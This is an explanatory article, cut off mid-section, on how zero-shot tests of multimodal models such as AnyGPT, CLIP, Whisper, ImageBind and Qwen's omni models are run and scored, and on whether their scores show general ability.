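# Zero-shot evaluation of multimodal models across image, music and speech

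## What a zero-shot test is and how it is scored

Zero-shot evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a task without first training it on that task's data. Researchers give a generally trained model test items from an established dataset and score its output. The practice spread with large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, and it now extends to models that also handle pictures, speech and music. A captioning system trained on one collection of photographs may do well on more photographs from that collection simply because they resemble each other. Zero-shot tests appeal to developers because a model that does well without such training seems to have learned something more general.

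Researchers disagree about how much zero-shot scores show about a model's general abilities. In *AnyGPT*, Zhan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested a model of the same name that takes in and produces four modalities, or kinds of data: text, images, speech and music. They ran all their tests in a zero-shot mode that, they wrote, "requires the model to generalize to an unknown test distribution", and they took the scores as a sign of generalist abilities across the four modalities.

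### Two ways to build a generalist multimodal model

A multimodal model handles more than one modality. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (2024), a review of the field, reserves the term "generalist" for models whose internal representations transfer widely between modalities. In practice such a model is a single network, usually built on a language model, that accepts or produces several kinds of data. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that the network computes with. Images and sounds must be converted to a comparable form, and there are two common designs for doing this.

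One design attaches encoders to a language model that has already been trained. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a sound into embeddings. *AnyMAL* (Moon, Madotto and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, does this with LLaMA-2, a language model of 70 billion parameters. For each modality, the researchers took an existing encoder and trained a small adapter that projects its output into the language model's word-embedding space. The language model then receives an image as a sequence of 64 to 256 embeddings, depending on the adapter, alongside the word embeddings. They trained the adapter on pairs, such as an image and its caption, to make each token of the correct caption as probable as possible. They kept the language model frozen, which made training faster and preserved the reasoning ability it had learned from text. *UnIVAL* (Shukor, Dancette and colleagues, 2023) has a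 similar layout with about 0.25 billion parameters, but all its parts were trained. Models with attached encoders normally produce only text.

The other design gives the language model a larger vocabulary. A tokenizer, here a network that compresses a picture or sound clip, matches each piece to an entry in a fixed list called a codebook, and the entry's number becomes a token. AnyGPT has 8,192 image tokens and uses 32 of them for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Its codebook for speech has 1,024 entries, and each second of speech takes 50 tokens. Its codebook for music has 8,192 entries, and each second takes 200 tokens, so five seconds of music, the most AnyGPT can handle, takes 1,000. Zhan and colleagues added these 17,408 tokens to the vocabulary of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and trained it to predict the next token, whatever its kind. Because the model can also output the new tokens,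 a de-tokenizer can turn them back into an image or a sound. Developers still build models, including *Apertus 1.5* (2026), this way, but some newer models use neither design. Google's Gemma 4 12B projects raw image patches and raw audio straight into its embedding space, without a separate encoder or codebook.

### Four meanings of "zero-shot"

"Zero" counts examples that the model did not get. Research communities disagree about what the examples would have been examples of.

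In the older computer-vision literature, the "shots" in "zero-shot" are examples of a class of object. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) describes the approach: a person defines a new category using attributes such as "black", "has ears" or "rugged" that the system has already learned from other categories, and the system must then recognise members of the new one. For the test to be fair, the training and test classes must not overlap. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which re-tested many such methods under one protocol, adds that researchers must not tune a method's settings on the test classes either. It also recommends a harder "generalised" version in which the possible answers include the training classes.

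*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) kept the term "zero-shot" but used it for tests on unseen datasets rather than unseen classes. The paper introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. CLIP may have seen thousands of captioned dogs in training, but it has not trained on the dataset used in the test. To classify a photograph, the researchers put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", embed the sentences and the photograph, and pick the sentence whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The sentence template alone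 raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name. *Contrastive Audio-Language Learning for Music* (Manco, Benetos and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to music. The better of its two models correctly identified the genre of 58.2% of clips with the bare label and 62.0% with a template.

For language models, "zero-shot" describes the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, a zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100. The paper's zero-shot illustration, reproduced in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting, asks for the French for "cheese" without giving any other translations. None of these settings changes the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions,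 GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The meaning of "few-shot" also varies between fields. The few-shot systems that the CLIP researchers used for comparison were trained by fitting a classifier to a handful of labelled images.

In speech research, "zero-shot" means that the model was not trained on the test speaker's voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft model that reads text aloud in a person's voice after a three-second recording of it. The training data held 60,000 hours of speech from about 7,000 people, none of whom were test speakers. The model receives the recording, its transcript and the new text, then speaks the new text in the same voice. In the terms used for GPT-3, the recording would be rather like one worked example.

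One paper can use "zero-shot" in several of these senses. AnyGPT's speech test is zero-shot in the voice sense because no speaker appears in both the training and test data. Its captioning test follows CLIP, with an extra condition: the model was "not fine-tuned nor pre-trained on downstream training samples". This means that neither its general training (pretraining) nor any later training on a narrower set of data (fine-tuning) used the dataset the test comes from, including the portion set aside for training. Moon and colleagues applied much the same standard to AnyMAL. One version had trained on instructions about pictures, some of them from the same photo collection as the test set VQAv2, so they marked its 67.8% there as not strictly zero-shot. The version without that training scored 64.2%.

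### One test from prompt to score

In image captioning, for example, AnyGPT's test uses photographs and human captions from Microsoft COCO. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes this data and the server that scores submitted captions. The test follows a standard division of the data called the Karpathy split, which has 113,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, with five human captions for each image (*Image Captioning*, 2019). A zero-shot test does not use the 113,000 training images, which a specialised captioning system would learn from.

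Zhan and colleagues tested the base model, before the additional training that taught it to hold conversations. The tokenizer takes a test photograph at 224 by 224 pixels and returns 32 code numbers, called image tokens. These go into a prompt that follows the templates used in pretraining. The prompt contains a label for the human speaker, an instruction such as "describe this image", the image tokens between special markers, and a label that opens the model's turn. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step, extends them, and returns the best one at the end. A scoring program compares that caption with the human captions for the photograph, and the test result is the average score over all the images.

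When a test asks for an image, speech or music, AnyGPT samples tokens, choosing at random among the more likely ones, so two runs on the same prompt give different outputs. Wang and colleagues ran each of their experiments three times and reported the average.

The full set of AnyGPT tests, with the measure for each, looks like this:

| Task | Test data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an image | COCO, Karpathy test split | CIDEr |
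| Generate an image from a caption | 30,000 images' captions from the COCO validation set | CLIPScore |
| Transcribe speech | LibriSpeech, test-clean portion | Word error rate |
| Read a text aloud in a given voice | VCTK | Word error rate and speaker similarity |
| Describe music; generate music from a description | MusicCaps | CLAP score |

### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) measures how far a transcript departs from what the speaker said. A program lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. The changes are substitutions (S), where the transcript has the wrong word, deletions (D), where it lacks a word, and insertions (I), where it has one too many. With N words in the correct text,

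WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "she put the kettle on the stove and waited by the window for the rain to stop before going out", which is 20 words. The transcript has "settle" for "kettle" and leaves out the "the" before "rain". That is one substitution and one deletion, so the error rate is 2/20, or 10%. A lower rate is better. Because insertions also count as errors, a transcript with many extra words can score above 100%. For a whole test set, evaluators usually add up the errors in all the recordings and divide by the total number of words spoken.

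The same measure also works for speech synthesis. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the program compares the transcript with the text the model had to read. Wang and colleagues used a version of HuBERT as the recogniser, and Zhan and colleagues used Whisper. The recogniser's own mistakes affect the score, so both groups also ran real recordings through their recognisers, which gave error rates of 2.2% and 1.9% on their respective test sets.

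### CIDEr

CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with the captions that people wrote for the same image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted a measure of consensus, meaning closeness to the way most people describe the picture. The calculation cuts every caption into n-grams, which are runs of one, two, three or four consecutive words, and gives each a weight:

weight = (share of the caption's n-grams that are this one) × log(images in the dataset / images whose human captions contain it)

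Rare phrases therefore count much more than common ones. The weights of a caption form a list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares two such lists by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Lists with the same proportions score 1, and lists with no phrases in common score 0. For each n-gram length, CIDEr averages this similarity over the human captions, and it then averages the four results.

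Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, and for one of them the model's caption is "a dog runs" and a human caption is "a dog sleeps". The word "a" appears in the captions of all 1,000 images, so its weight is log 1, which is 0. "Dog" appears in the captions of 100 images, so its weight is log 10, about 2.3. "Runs" and "sleeps" each appear in the captions of 10 images, so their weight is log 100, about 4.6. Each word makes up one third of its caption, so that factor cancels out. The only shared word with a nonzero weight is "dog", which contributes 2.3 × 2.3 = 5.3. Each caption's squared weights add up to 5.3 + 21.2 = 26.5, so the similarity is 5.3/26.5, or 0.2. If the other four human captions give similarities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the average for single words is 0.24. If pairs, triples and runs of four words average 0.12, 0.04 and 0, the caption's CIDEr is 0.10.

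The COCO server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. Unlike the original, it does not reduce words to their stems, so "fishes" and "fishing" no longer match. It gives no credit for repeating a phrase more often than the human caption does. If the two captions differ in length by d words, it multiplies the score by exp(−d²/72), which is 0.61 for six words. Finally, it multiplies the result by 10, and papers usually multiply again by 100. The 0.10 above would appear in a results table as 100, and AnyGPT's 107.5 is on that scale.

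### Scores from embeddings

CLIPScore, CLAP score and speaker similarity all use another neural network to turn the two things being compared into embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed using CLIP to grade captions without any human caption to compare against. In their formula

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

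the cosine is that of CLIP's two embeddings. They never saw a negative value, and the values they did see ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the score to a range of about 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.28 gives a CLIPScore of 0.70. Image generation uses the measure the other way round: the caption is fixed and the score goes to the picture. Some papers print the bare cosine, in which case 0.28 and 0.70 can describe the same image.

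CLAP is the counterpart of CLIP for sound. According to *T-CLAP* (2024), training raises the similarity between each audio clip and its own caption and lowers the similarity between the clip and other clips' captions. The CLAP score is cos(audio, text), usually without a scaling factor. *AQAScore* (2026) uses the plain cosine, while *Human-CLAP* (2025) sets negative values to zero. For two clips with cosines of 0.15 and −0.05, the average is 0.05 by the plain formula and 0.075 by the clipped one. There are several versions of the CLAP network, so it is good practice to name the one used, as *Exploring Representation Autoencoders for Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) does. For music captioning, Zhan and colleagues computed the score twice per clip, once with the human-written caption and once with AnyGPT's, and compared the averages.

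Speaker similarity is computed from embeddings of the voice, usually taken from WavLM-TDNN, a network for speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings come from the same person). The score is the cosine between the embedding of the generated speech and that of the short recording the model had to imitate, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, the three-number embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) have a dot product of 8 and a Euclidean length of 3 each, so their similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. Real embeddings are much longer. *TacoLM* (2024), which describes another speech system, gives 0.86 as the value above which the network counts two clips as the same speaker. But pairs of real recordings by the same person averaged only 0.754 in the LibriSpeech test by Wang and colleagues, while Zhan and colleagues report 0.93 for real speech on VCTK. A model's score should therefore be reported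 with the real-speech score from the same experiment. In AnyGPT, moreover, the language model determines the content of the speech, and a separate voice-cloning model determines how the voice sounds.

### Accuracy, chance and the text-only baseline

Many tests of understanding are multiple-choice, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing gets 1/k of the questions right on average when there are k options, so 25% on a four-option test is no better than chance. Some researchers rescale the score to (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns 40% on such a test into 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. Luck also matters on small tests. With 100 four-option questions, random guessing gets between about 17 and 33 right about 95% of the time.

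The meaning of a score depends on the number of options. Manco and colleagues obtained 62.0% on a test with ten genres, which is far above the 10% expected by chance. *Don't CLAP* (2026) uses a choice between a correct caption for a piece of music and a copy of that caption with one property altered, such as the timbre. Chance on that test is 50%, and the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio averaged 68.1%.

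People can also answer some questions better than chance without seeing the picture. Most would guess that a banana is yellow, for example. Researchers measure this with a text-only baseline, in which they give the same model the same questions without the image or audio and record its accuracy. *Don't CLAP* compares Qwen2-Audio's choices with and without the recording.

The text-prior rate is a model's accuracy without the image or audio divided by its accuracy with it. If a model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them, the rate is 0.75. If it scores 90% with the images and 25%, the chance level, without them, the rate is 0.28. The rate rarely reaches zero, because a model can still guess some answers correctly. Moon and colleagues tried to keep models from answering from the text alone by requiring their question writers to make every question unanswerable without the image, video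 or sound.

### Cross-modal alignment and contamination

Developers mostly want these scores as evidence of cross-modal alignment, meaning that the model links the same content across modalities, such as a picture of a dog, a bark and the word "dog". (This is unrelated to aligning an AI system's goals with human ones.) Moon and colleagues measured alignment with captioning because they reasoned that describing a picture takes little further thought, so the size of the language model should matter less than the link between image and text. Their versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 99.5 and 95.9 on COCO captions, which fits that reasoning. Zhan and colleagues pretrained AnyGPT mainly on images, speech and music each paired with text, hoping that text would align the three with one another. The scored tests also run between text and each of the other modalities, in both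 directions, and none goes directly from an image to music.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score can reflect memorized answers. Under the definitions above, a GPT-3-style prompt with no examples is still zero-shot if the test questions were on a web page in the training data, and so is a CLIP-style test on photographs that the training crawl happened to include. The AnyGPT condition is stricter because it also rules out pretraining on the dataset's training samples. Hessel and colleagues had the same concern about using CLIP to grade captions, so they tested it on 250 of their own photographs that had never been on the internet.

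## The case that zero-shot scores show general ability

Some researchers take zero-shot scores as evidence of general ability because a tuned model's score can overstate how well it would do on other data. Every dataset has its own regularities, such as photographs that all come from one website or speakers who all read aloud from books, and a tuned model can learn them. A model that has never trained on the dataset had no opportunity to learn them, so its success is most naturally explained by an ability that carries over to new data.

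Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) made this point by comparing machines with people in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. A person usually takes a test with little or no practice on that dataset, so a human score measures how well someone copes with unfamiliar material. A machine normally takes the test after long training on material from the same source, so its score measures a different ability. A zero-shot test puts the machine in roughly the person's position.

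A single network that can caption photographs, transcribe speech and describe music without tuning for any of these tasks has presumably also linked each modality to language, and perhaps through language to the others. Zhan and colleagues said they tested AnyGPT to find out how well pretraining had aligned the modalities.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, makes this argument with two reservations. First, a zero-shot model can still exploit a misleading pattern if it appears in both the pretraining data and the test. Second, some datasets don't correspond to a clear real-world task. Reading house numbers in street photographs is a clear task, but it is hard to say what task CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of common objects, represents. On datasets like CIFAR-10, according to the paper, a zero-shot score measures how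 well the model handles a new source of images more than whether it can do a new task.

### CLIP and the shifted versions of ImageNet

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet equalled that of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Visual N-Grams, an earlier model, had scored 11.5% on the same kind of zero-shot test. Equal accuracy on ImageNet does not show that CLIP handles other images better than ResNet-50 does, so the researchers also tested CLIP on seven datasets that contain largely the same kinds of object in different pictures. These include sketches, video frames, and photographs that another team newly collected using ImageNet's original procedure.

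Classifiers trained on ImageNet do badly on these shifted sets. ResNet-101, for example, makes five times as many mistakes there as on ImageNet's own validation images. Taori and colleagues had found in 2020 that the drop is predictable. If one knows a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a straight line fitted to many earlier models (after a transformation of the percentages) gives its expected accuracy on the shifted sets. They proposed to measure robustness by what a model achieves beyond that line:

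effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted sets − accuracy that the line predicts

If models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 50% on the shifted sets, a new model that gets 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of 15 points. All the zero-shot CLIP models had effective robustness well above zero, and they reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

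In an experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of tuning, the researchers kept CLIP's image embeddings fixed and fitted a simple classifier to them with ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equated with about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the set that copied ImageNet's procedure, fell by between 1.9 and 4.7 points on four others, and hardly changed on the two sets of video frames. The classifier kept more of its effective robustness when it was fitted to fewer labelled images per class. Since the embeddings did not change, the 9.2-point gain seems to reflect knowledge specific to ImageNet.

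The researchers did not claim that much. They said they could not tell whether the gain came from misleading regularities, or whether other models and other ways of tuning would behave the same way. They also noted that CLIP's large and varied training data might account for much of its robustness, with or without later tuning.

CLIP's generality was also uneven. On 27 datasets, the CLIP researchers compared the zero-shot model with a classifier trained on each dataset's labelled images, using ResNet-50's embeddings. CLIP won on 16 of them. It was more than 20 points ahead on makes of car and kinds of food, but more than 10 points behind on flowers and aircraft. It was weak at counting objects, finding tumours in tissue images and judging the distance to the nearest car. The researchers also estimated how many labelled images per class a classifier on CLIP's embeddings would need to match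 the zero-shot score. The median was 5.4, with a range from less than one to 184 across datasets. These results support a broad reading in the sense that one model, without tuning for each task, was competitive on most of a long list of tasks, though it failed badly at several.

### Whisper and the recognisers tuned on LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, was for years a standard test of English speech recognition. In 2015 the Deep Speech 2 paper put the human word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test set at 5.8%. By 2022 the best systems had reached 1.4%. But on other recordings, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person.

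Whisper was the alternative that Radford and colleagues proposed. It learned from 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and they tested it on existing datasets without using any of the training portions, so that, in their words, they were "measuring broad generalization". For the main comparison they chose a recogniser that did equally well on LibriSpeech, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on that dataset, and ran both models on other recordings. These are some of the word error rates:

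| Test set | wav2vec 2.0, tuned on LibriSpeech | Whisper Large V2, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean portion | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder portion | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| WSJ (read newspaper text) | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CHiME-6 (conversation in noisy homes) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
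| Average of all 13 sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average across the 13 sets. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, had an unimpressive word error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, but on the other sets it was about as good as the best recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. Radford and colleagues also sent 25 recordings to professional transcription services. The most accurate service, which used computer assistance, beat Whisper by 1.15 percentage points, and the human-only services beat Whisper by a fraction of a point. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) still counts zero-shot performance among the key findings about Whisper.

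However, the comparison changes two things at once. Whisper was not tuned on LibriSpeech, and it was also trained on far more, and far more varied, audio. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the data matter most. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on only 3,405 hours of audio, its average error rate on their English test sets was 30.5%, compared with 9.9% for the same design trained on the full 681,070 hours. The small-data model had no more tuning to any test set than the full one, but it did about as badly as wav2vec 2.0 did on a similar list of test sets, so leaving out the tuning was not enough to make it robust.

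Whisper generalised to new voices, microphones and rooms within the languages it was trained on. The amount of training speech in a language closely predicted the error rate (the squared correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83), and the error rate halved with each sixteenfold increase in data. When Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on identifying the spoken language, it was right 64.5% of the time, against 77.7% for the best supervised system, partly because its training data had nothing in 20 of the 102 languages.

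The comparison may also be slightly biased in Whisper's favour. Before scoring both systems, the researchers used a program to remove harmless formatting differences. They had developed it by looking at cases where the standard measure penalised Whisper unfairly, and they warned that it might suit Whisper's style of transcription.

### ImageBind and pairs that never met in training

CLIP was trained on images paired with text and Whisper on speech paired with text, and both were tested on the same pairings. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could link modalities it had never seen together. The model, built at Meta, handles six modalities: images, text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings.

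Each modality has its own encoder. Girdhar and colleagues took CLIP-style image and text encoders that others had already trained, and froze them. They then trained the remaining encoders on natural pairs, such as a video and its soundtrack or a photograph and its depth map, so that a sound's embedding moved close to that of the matching picture. The training never paired sounds with text, but because text and audio were both close to images, they should have ended up close to each other. The researchers compared this with machine translation, where a system trained on several language pairs can sometimes translate between two languages it never saw paired.

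"ImageBind: One Embedding Space To Bind Them All" calls its model's ability to classify sounds "emergent zero-shot" classification. The test works like CLIP's, with sounds in place of photographs. On ESC, a collection of environmental sounds in 50 classes, ImageBind was right 66.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. AudioCLIP, which had trained on sounds paired with class names, got 68.6%, and the best system trained on the task itself got 97.0%. In another test, the model had to find the recording among 1,045 that matched a written description. It ranked the right one first 6.0% of the time, twice the rate of AVFIC, a model that had learned from automatically matched sounds and texts. The best supervised system got 12.6%.

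Using a larger image encoder in ImageBind, while keeping the other encoders the same size, raised accuracy by 4 points on audio and 7 on depth maps. This fits the idea that images link the other modalities in the shared space. However, one of the audio tests used AudioSet, which also supplied the training videos. ImageBind was not trained on AudioSet's labels, but AnyGPT's stricter condition would still exclude that test.

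Of the three models, ImageBind most directly supports the idea that a zero-shot score can reveal cross-modal alignment, because its training linked sound to words only through pictures. Girdhar and colleagues conceded that its embeddings lag behind those of specialist models. ImageBind also only matches inputs, so it cannot hold a conversation about a sound or write a caption for one.

### AnyGPT's design and its results

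AnyGPT applied a similar idea inside one language model, using text instead of images to connect the other modalities. To reduce the language model's work on images and speech, Zhan and colleagues gave it tokens that carry mainly meaning and left the fine detail to other networks. For images, a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, takes the 32 tokens and fills in whatever they leave out. For speech, the tokenizer describes each fiftieth of a second with eight codes. The language model handles only the first, which carries the content, and a separate network adds the other seven while imitating the voice in a three-second recording. For music, the language model predicts all four codes for each fiftieth of a second, one after another, and a decoder turns them into sound.

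AnyGPT's scores for generating pictures and reading text aloud reflect the language model and its helper networks together. Its scores for describing pictures and transcribing speech depend on the tokenizer and the language model.

These are the full results, with the systems that Zhan and colleagues chose for comparison:

| Task | Measure | AnyGPT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text (COCO) | CIDEr, higher is better | 107.5 | SEED-LLaMA 123.6; DreamLLM 115.4; Emu 112.4; InstructBLIP 102.2; Flamingo 84.3 (80 billion parameters) and 79.4 (9 billion) |
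| Text to image (COCO) | CLIPScore, higher is better | 0.65 | SEED-LLaMA 0.69; GILL 0.67; Emu 0.66 |
| Speech to text (LibriSpeech) | Word error rate, lower is better | 8.5% | wav2vec 2.0 2.7%; Whisper Large V2 2.7%; people 5.8% |
| Text to speech (VCTK) | Word error rate, lower is better | 8.5% | USLM 6.5%; VALL-E 7.9%; real recordings 1.9% |
| Text to speech (VCTK) | Speaker similarity, higher is better | 0.77 | USLM 0.84; VALL-E 0.75; real recordings 0.93 |
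| Text to music (MusicCaps) | CLAP score, higher is better | 0.14 | Moûsai 0.23; Riffusion 0.19 |
| Music to text (MusicCaps) | CLAP score, higher is better | 0.11 | human-written captions 0.16 |

In the abstract, Zhan and colleagues described this performance as "comparable to specialized models across all modalities". That description is fair for images, although the rivals there are mostly general image-and-language models rather than captioning specialists. AnyGPT beat three of the six entries on captions and also outscored both AnyMAL versions. Some rivals had trained on COCO's training samples and AnyGPT had not, which may explain part of its gap to the leaders. In image generation, AnyGPT came last of four, but the four scores spanned only 0.04.

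The speech synthesis results are also close. AnyGPT's word error rate was 0.6 points worse than VALL-E's and its speaker similarity was slightly better, though the similarity comes mostly from the separate voice network. USLM did better than either model on both measures.

"Comparable" does not fit AnyGPT's results in speech recognition or music generation. On LibriSpeech, it made about three times as many errors as either specialist, and more than the human estimate. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters against AnyGPT's 7 billion, had a lower error rate (6.7%), although the two groups may have cleaned up the transcripts differently before counting errors. In music generation, AnyGPT came last of three by some distance. Riffusion and Moûsai both scored higher than real recordings paired with their own captions (0.16), so the CLAP score needs some caution here. For music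 captioning, Zhan and colleagues gave only the human captions for comparison, with no rival model. They argued that existing measures capture musical descriptions poorly because listeners disagree about them.

The scores can show general ability without AnyGPT beating its rivals, however, since each rival in the table competes in one non-text modality and AnyGPT attempts three with one language model. The scores do need to be much higher than an unaligned model could get. For speech recognition they plainly are, because a network that had not connected sounds to words could not get nine words in ten right, although AnyGPT's training speech did include many thousands of hours of other audiobooks. A CIDEr of 107.5 is similarly hard to reach without using the picture. The case is weakest for music. Zhan and colleagues did not report what score a caption for the wrong piece would get, so 0.11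 against 0.16 could mean a good link between music and text or a slight one.

The six tasks AnyGPT was scored on also match its training. *MODUS* (2026), a paper on a later any-to-any model, says AnyGPT was trained mainly on text-to-any and any-to-text tasks, and all six are of those kinds. Showing a link between pictures and music would require a test like ImageBind's.

Zhan and colleagues demonstrated such combinations, but only as examples. They fine-tuned AnyGPT on 108,000 synthetic conversations. GPT-4 wrote the text, and other generative models made the pictures, speech and music. AnyGPT could then answer a photograph and a spoken request with a piece of music. The synthetic conversations contain exchanges of this kind, so the examples do not amount to an emergent ability in ImageBind's sense. The researchers noted that no benchmark existed for any-to-any models and called for one.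 They also reported that the training loss (the model's average error in predicting tokens) stayed higher than in single-modality training, which kept AnyGPT from its best performance in each modality.

### Model reports since 2025

Developers still make the argument from breadth, now with much longer lists of tests. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, publishes detailed reports on its "omni" models, which take in text, images, audio and video and answer in text or speech. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design in which a Thinker processes the input and writes the answer, and a Talker speaks it. The team kept this design in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and in its 2026 models. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), it claimed the best results to date across 215 audio and audio-visual subtasks and benchmarks, and a lead over Google's Gemini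 3.1 Pro on key audio tasks.

Developers still broadly follow AnyGPT's protocol, training one model and comparing it with other companies' models on many existing benchmarks. Smaller projects do the same. *OmniFysics* (2026) compares a model of 3 billion parameters with GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro in speech generation, and reports that it comes close to them. The tests themselves have changed more. The Qwen team's latest tables omit COCO captions, LibriSpeech and MusicCaps, and consist largely of questions with checkable answers, transcription of difficult recordings, and long tasks with tools. The meaning of "zero-shot" has also shifted. The Qwen3.5 report uses it, as speech researchers do, to describe copying a voice from a user's sample.

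The latest of these reports, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), covers a model called Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The table gives some of its scores and those that the Qwen team lists for three competitors, from Google, ByteDance and Meta:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Seed 2.0 Lite | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, transcription in 60 languages (word error rate, lower is better) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 32.1 | 23.6 |
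| MMAU, audio understanding | 81.8 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 63.5 |
| MuchoMusic-RUL, music understanding | 72.6 | 53.7 | 61.7 | 40.1 |
| HumMusQA, music understanding | 75.8 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| WorldSense, sound and picture together | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| Video-MME-v2, reasoning about video | 65.0 | 71.0 | 64.9 | – |

No model leads on every task. The Qwen model leads on music and MMAU, while Gemini 3.8 Flash leads on multilingual transcription and video. On image benchmarks, the Qwen model scored 91.8 on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, and 87.7 on RealWorldQA, which tests perception of everyday scenes.

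The most useful comparison for a broad reading of the scores is with the team's Qwen3.8-Flash, its baseline for text and images. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the omni model scored 91.0 and Qwen3.8-Flash 91.7. On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, the scores were 92.6 and 91.9, and on MathVision 91.8 and 90.6. AnyGPT's developers found that adding modalities made each one harder to learn. The Qwen team reports almost no such effect, as one would expect if a single set of weights can hold all these abilities.

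A model can score well on many tasks and still do very badly on one. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the model behind the claim about 215 subtasks, had a diarisation error rate of 88.1% on AliMeeting, a set of recorded meetings. Diarisation means working out who spoke when, and the error rate is the share of speaking time that a system misses or assigns wrongly. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash reduced it to 3.4%. Over the same generation, the error rate on FLEURS rose from 7.2% to 9.3%.

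Scores also depend on the set-up around the model. On LVOmniBench, which tests reasoning about long videos, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 63.3 when it took in the whole video at once and 73.6 when it could use tools to search for the relevant parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.7 in both set-ups, so it was ahead in the first and behind in the second.

The argument from untuned transfer assumes that the training data contained no examples close to the test, and current reports leave it less clear whether that is true. *Qwen3.8-Omni* describes an experiment that shows how much this can matter. The team asked the model to improve a much smaller one at transcribing Sichuan dialect. The large model listened to recordings, worked out where the smaller one went wrong, and built 3,413 training examples to fix the problems. The smaller model's character error rate fell from 25.79% to 15.30% on an evaluation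 set that the large model had chosen. If a few thousand well-chosen examples can remove two fifths of the errors, a good score is weaker evidence of general ability when the training data contained examples close to the test.

Zhan and colleagues stated that AnyGPT had not trained on samples from the tested datasets. In describing its evaluation set-up, the Qwen team names the rival models and explains the scoring conventions, but gives no such assurance about its own model. The team also trained that model to imitate the outputs of specialist "teacher" models for visual and audio understanding. This is a sensible way to build a capable system, but it makes it harder to tell from the scores how far the model's ability extends beyond its training.

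## The case for reading the scores narrowly

Researchers who doubt the broad reading argue that a single score can rise for reasons unrelated to seeing or hearing, because it counts right answers however the model reached them. They also argue that success on a collection of tests does not establish the general ability that developers infer from it, because the collection covers only the tasks that somebody chose to include.

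### Where right answers come from

A model may answer a question about a picture correctly because it perceives what the picture shows or because it remembers the item, or a very similar one, from its training data. It may also infer the answer from the wording of the question and the options, as it could if asked the colour of a banana, or guess correctly. Accuracy counts all these answers equally, so it doesn't show how many were reached in each way.

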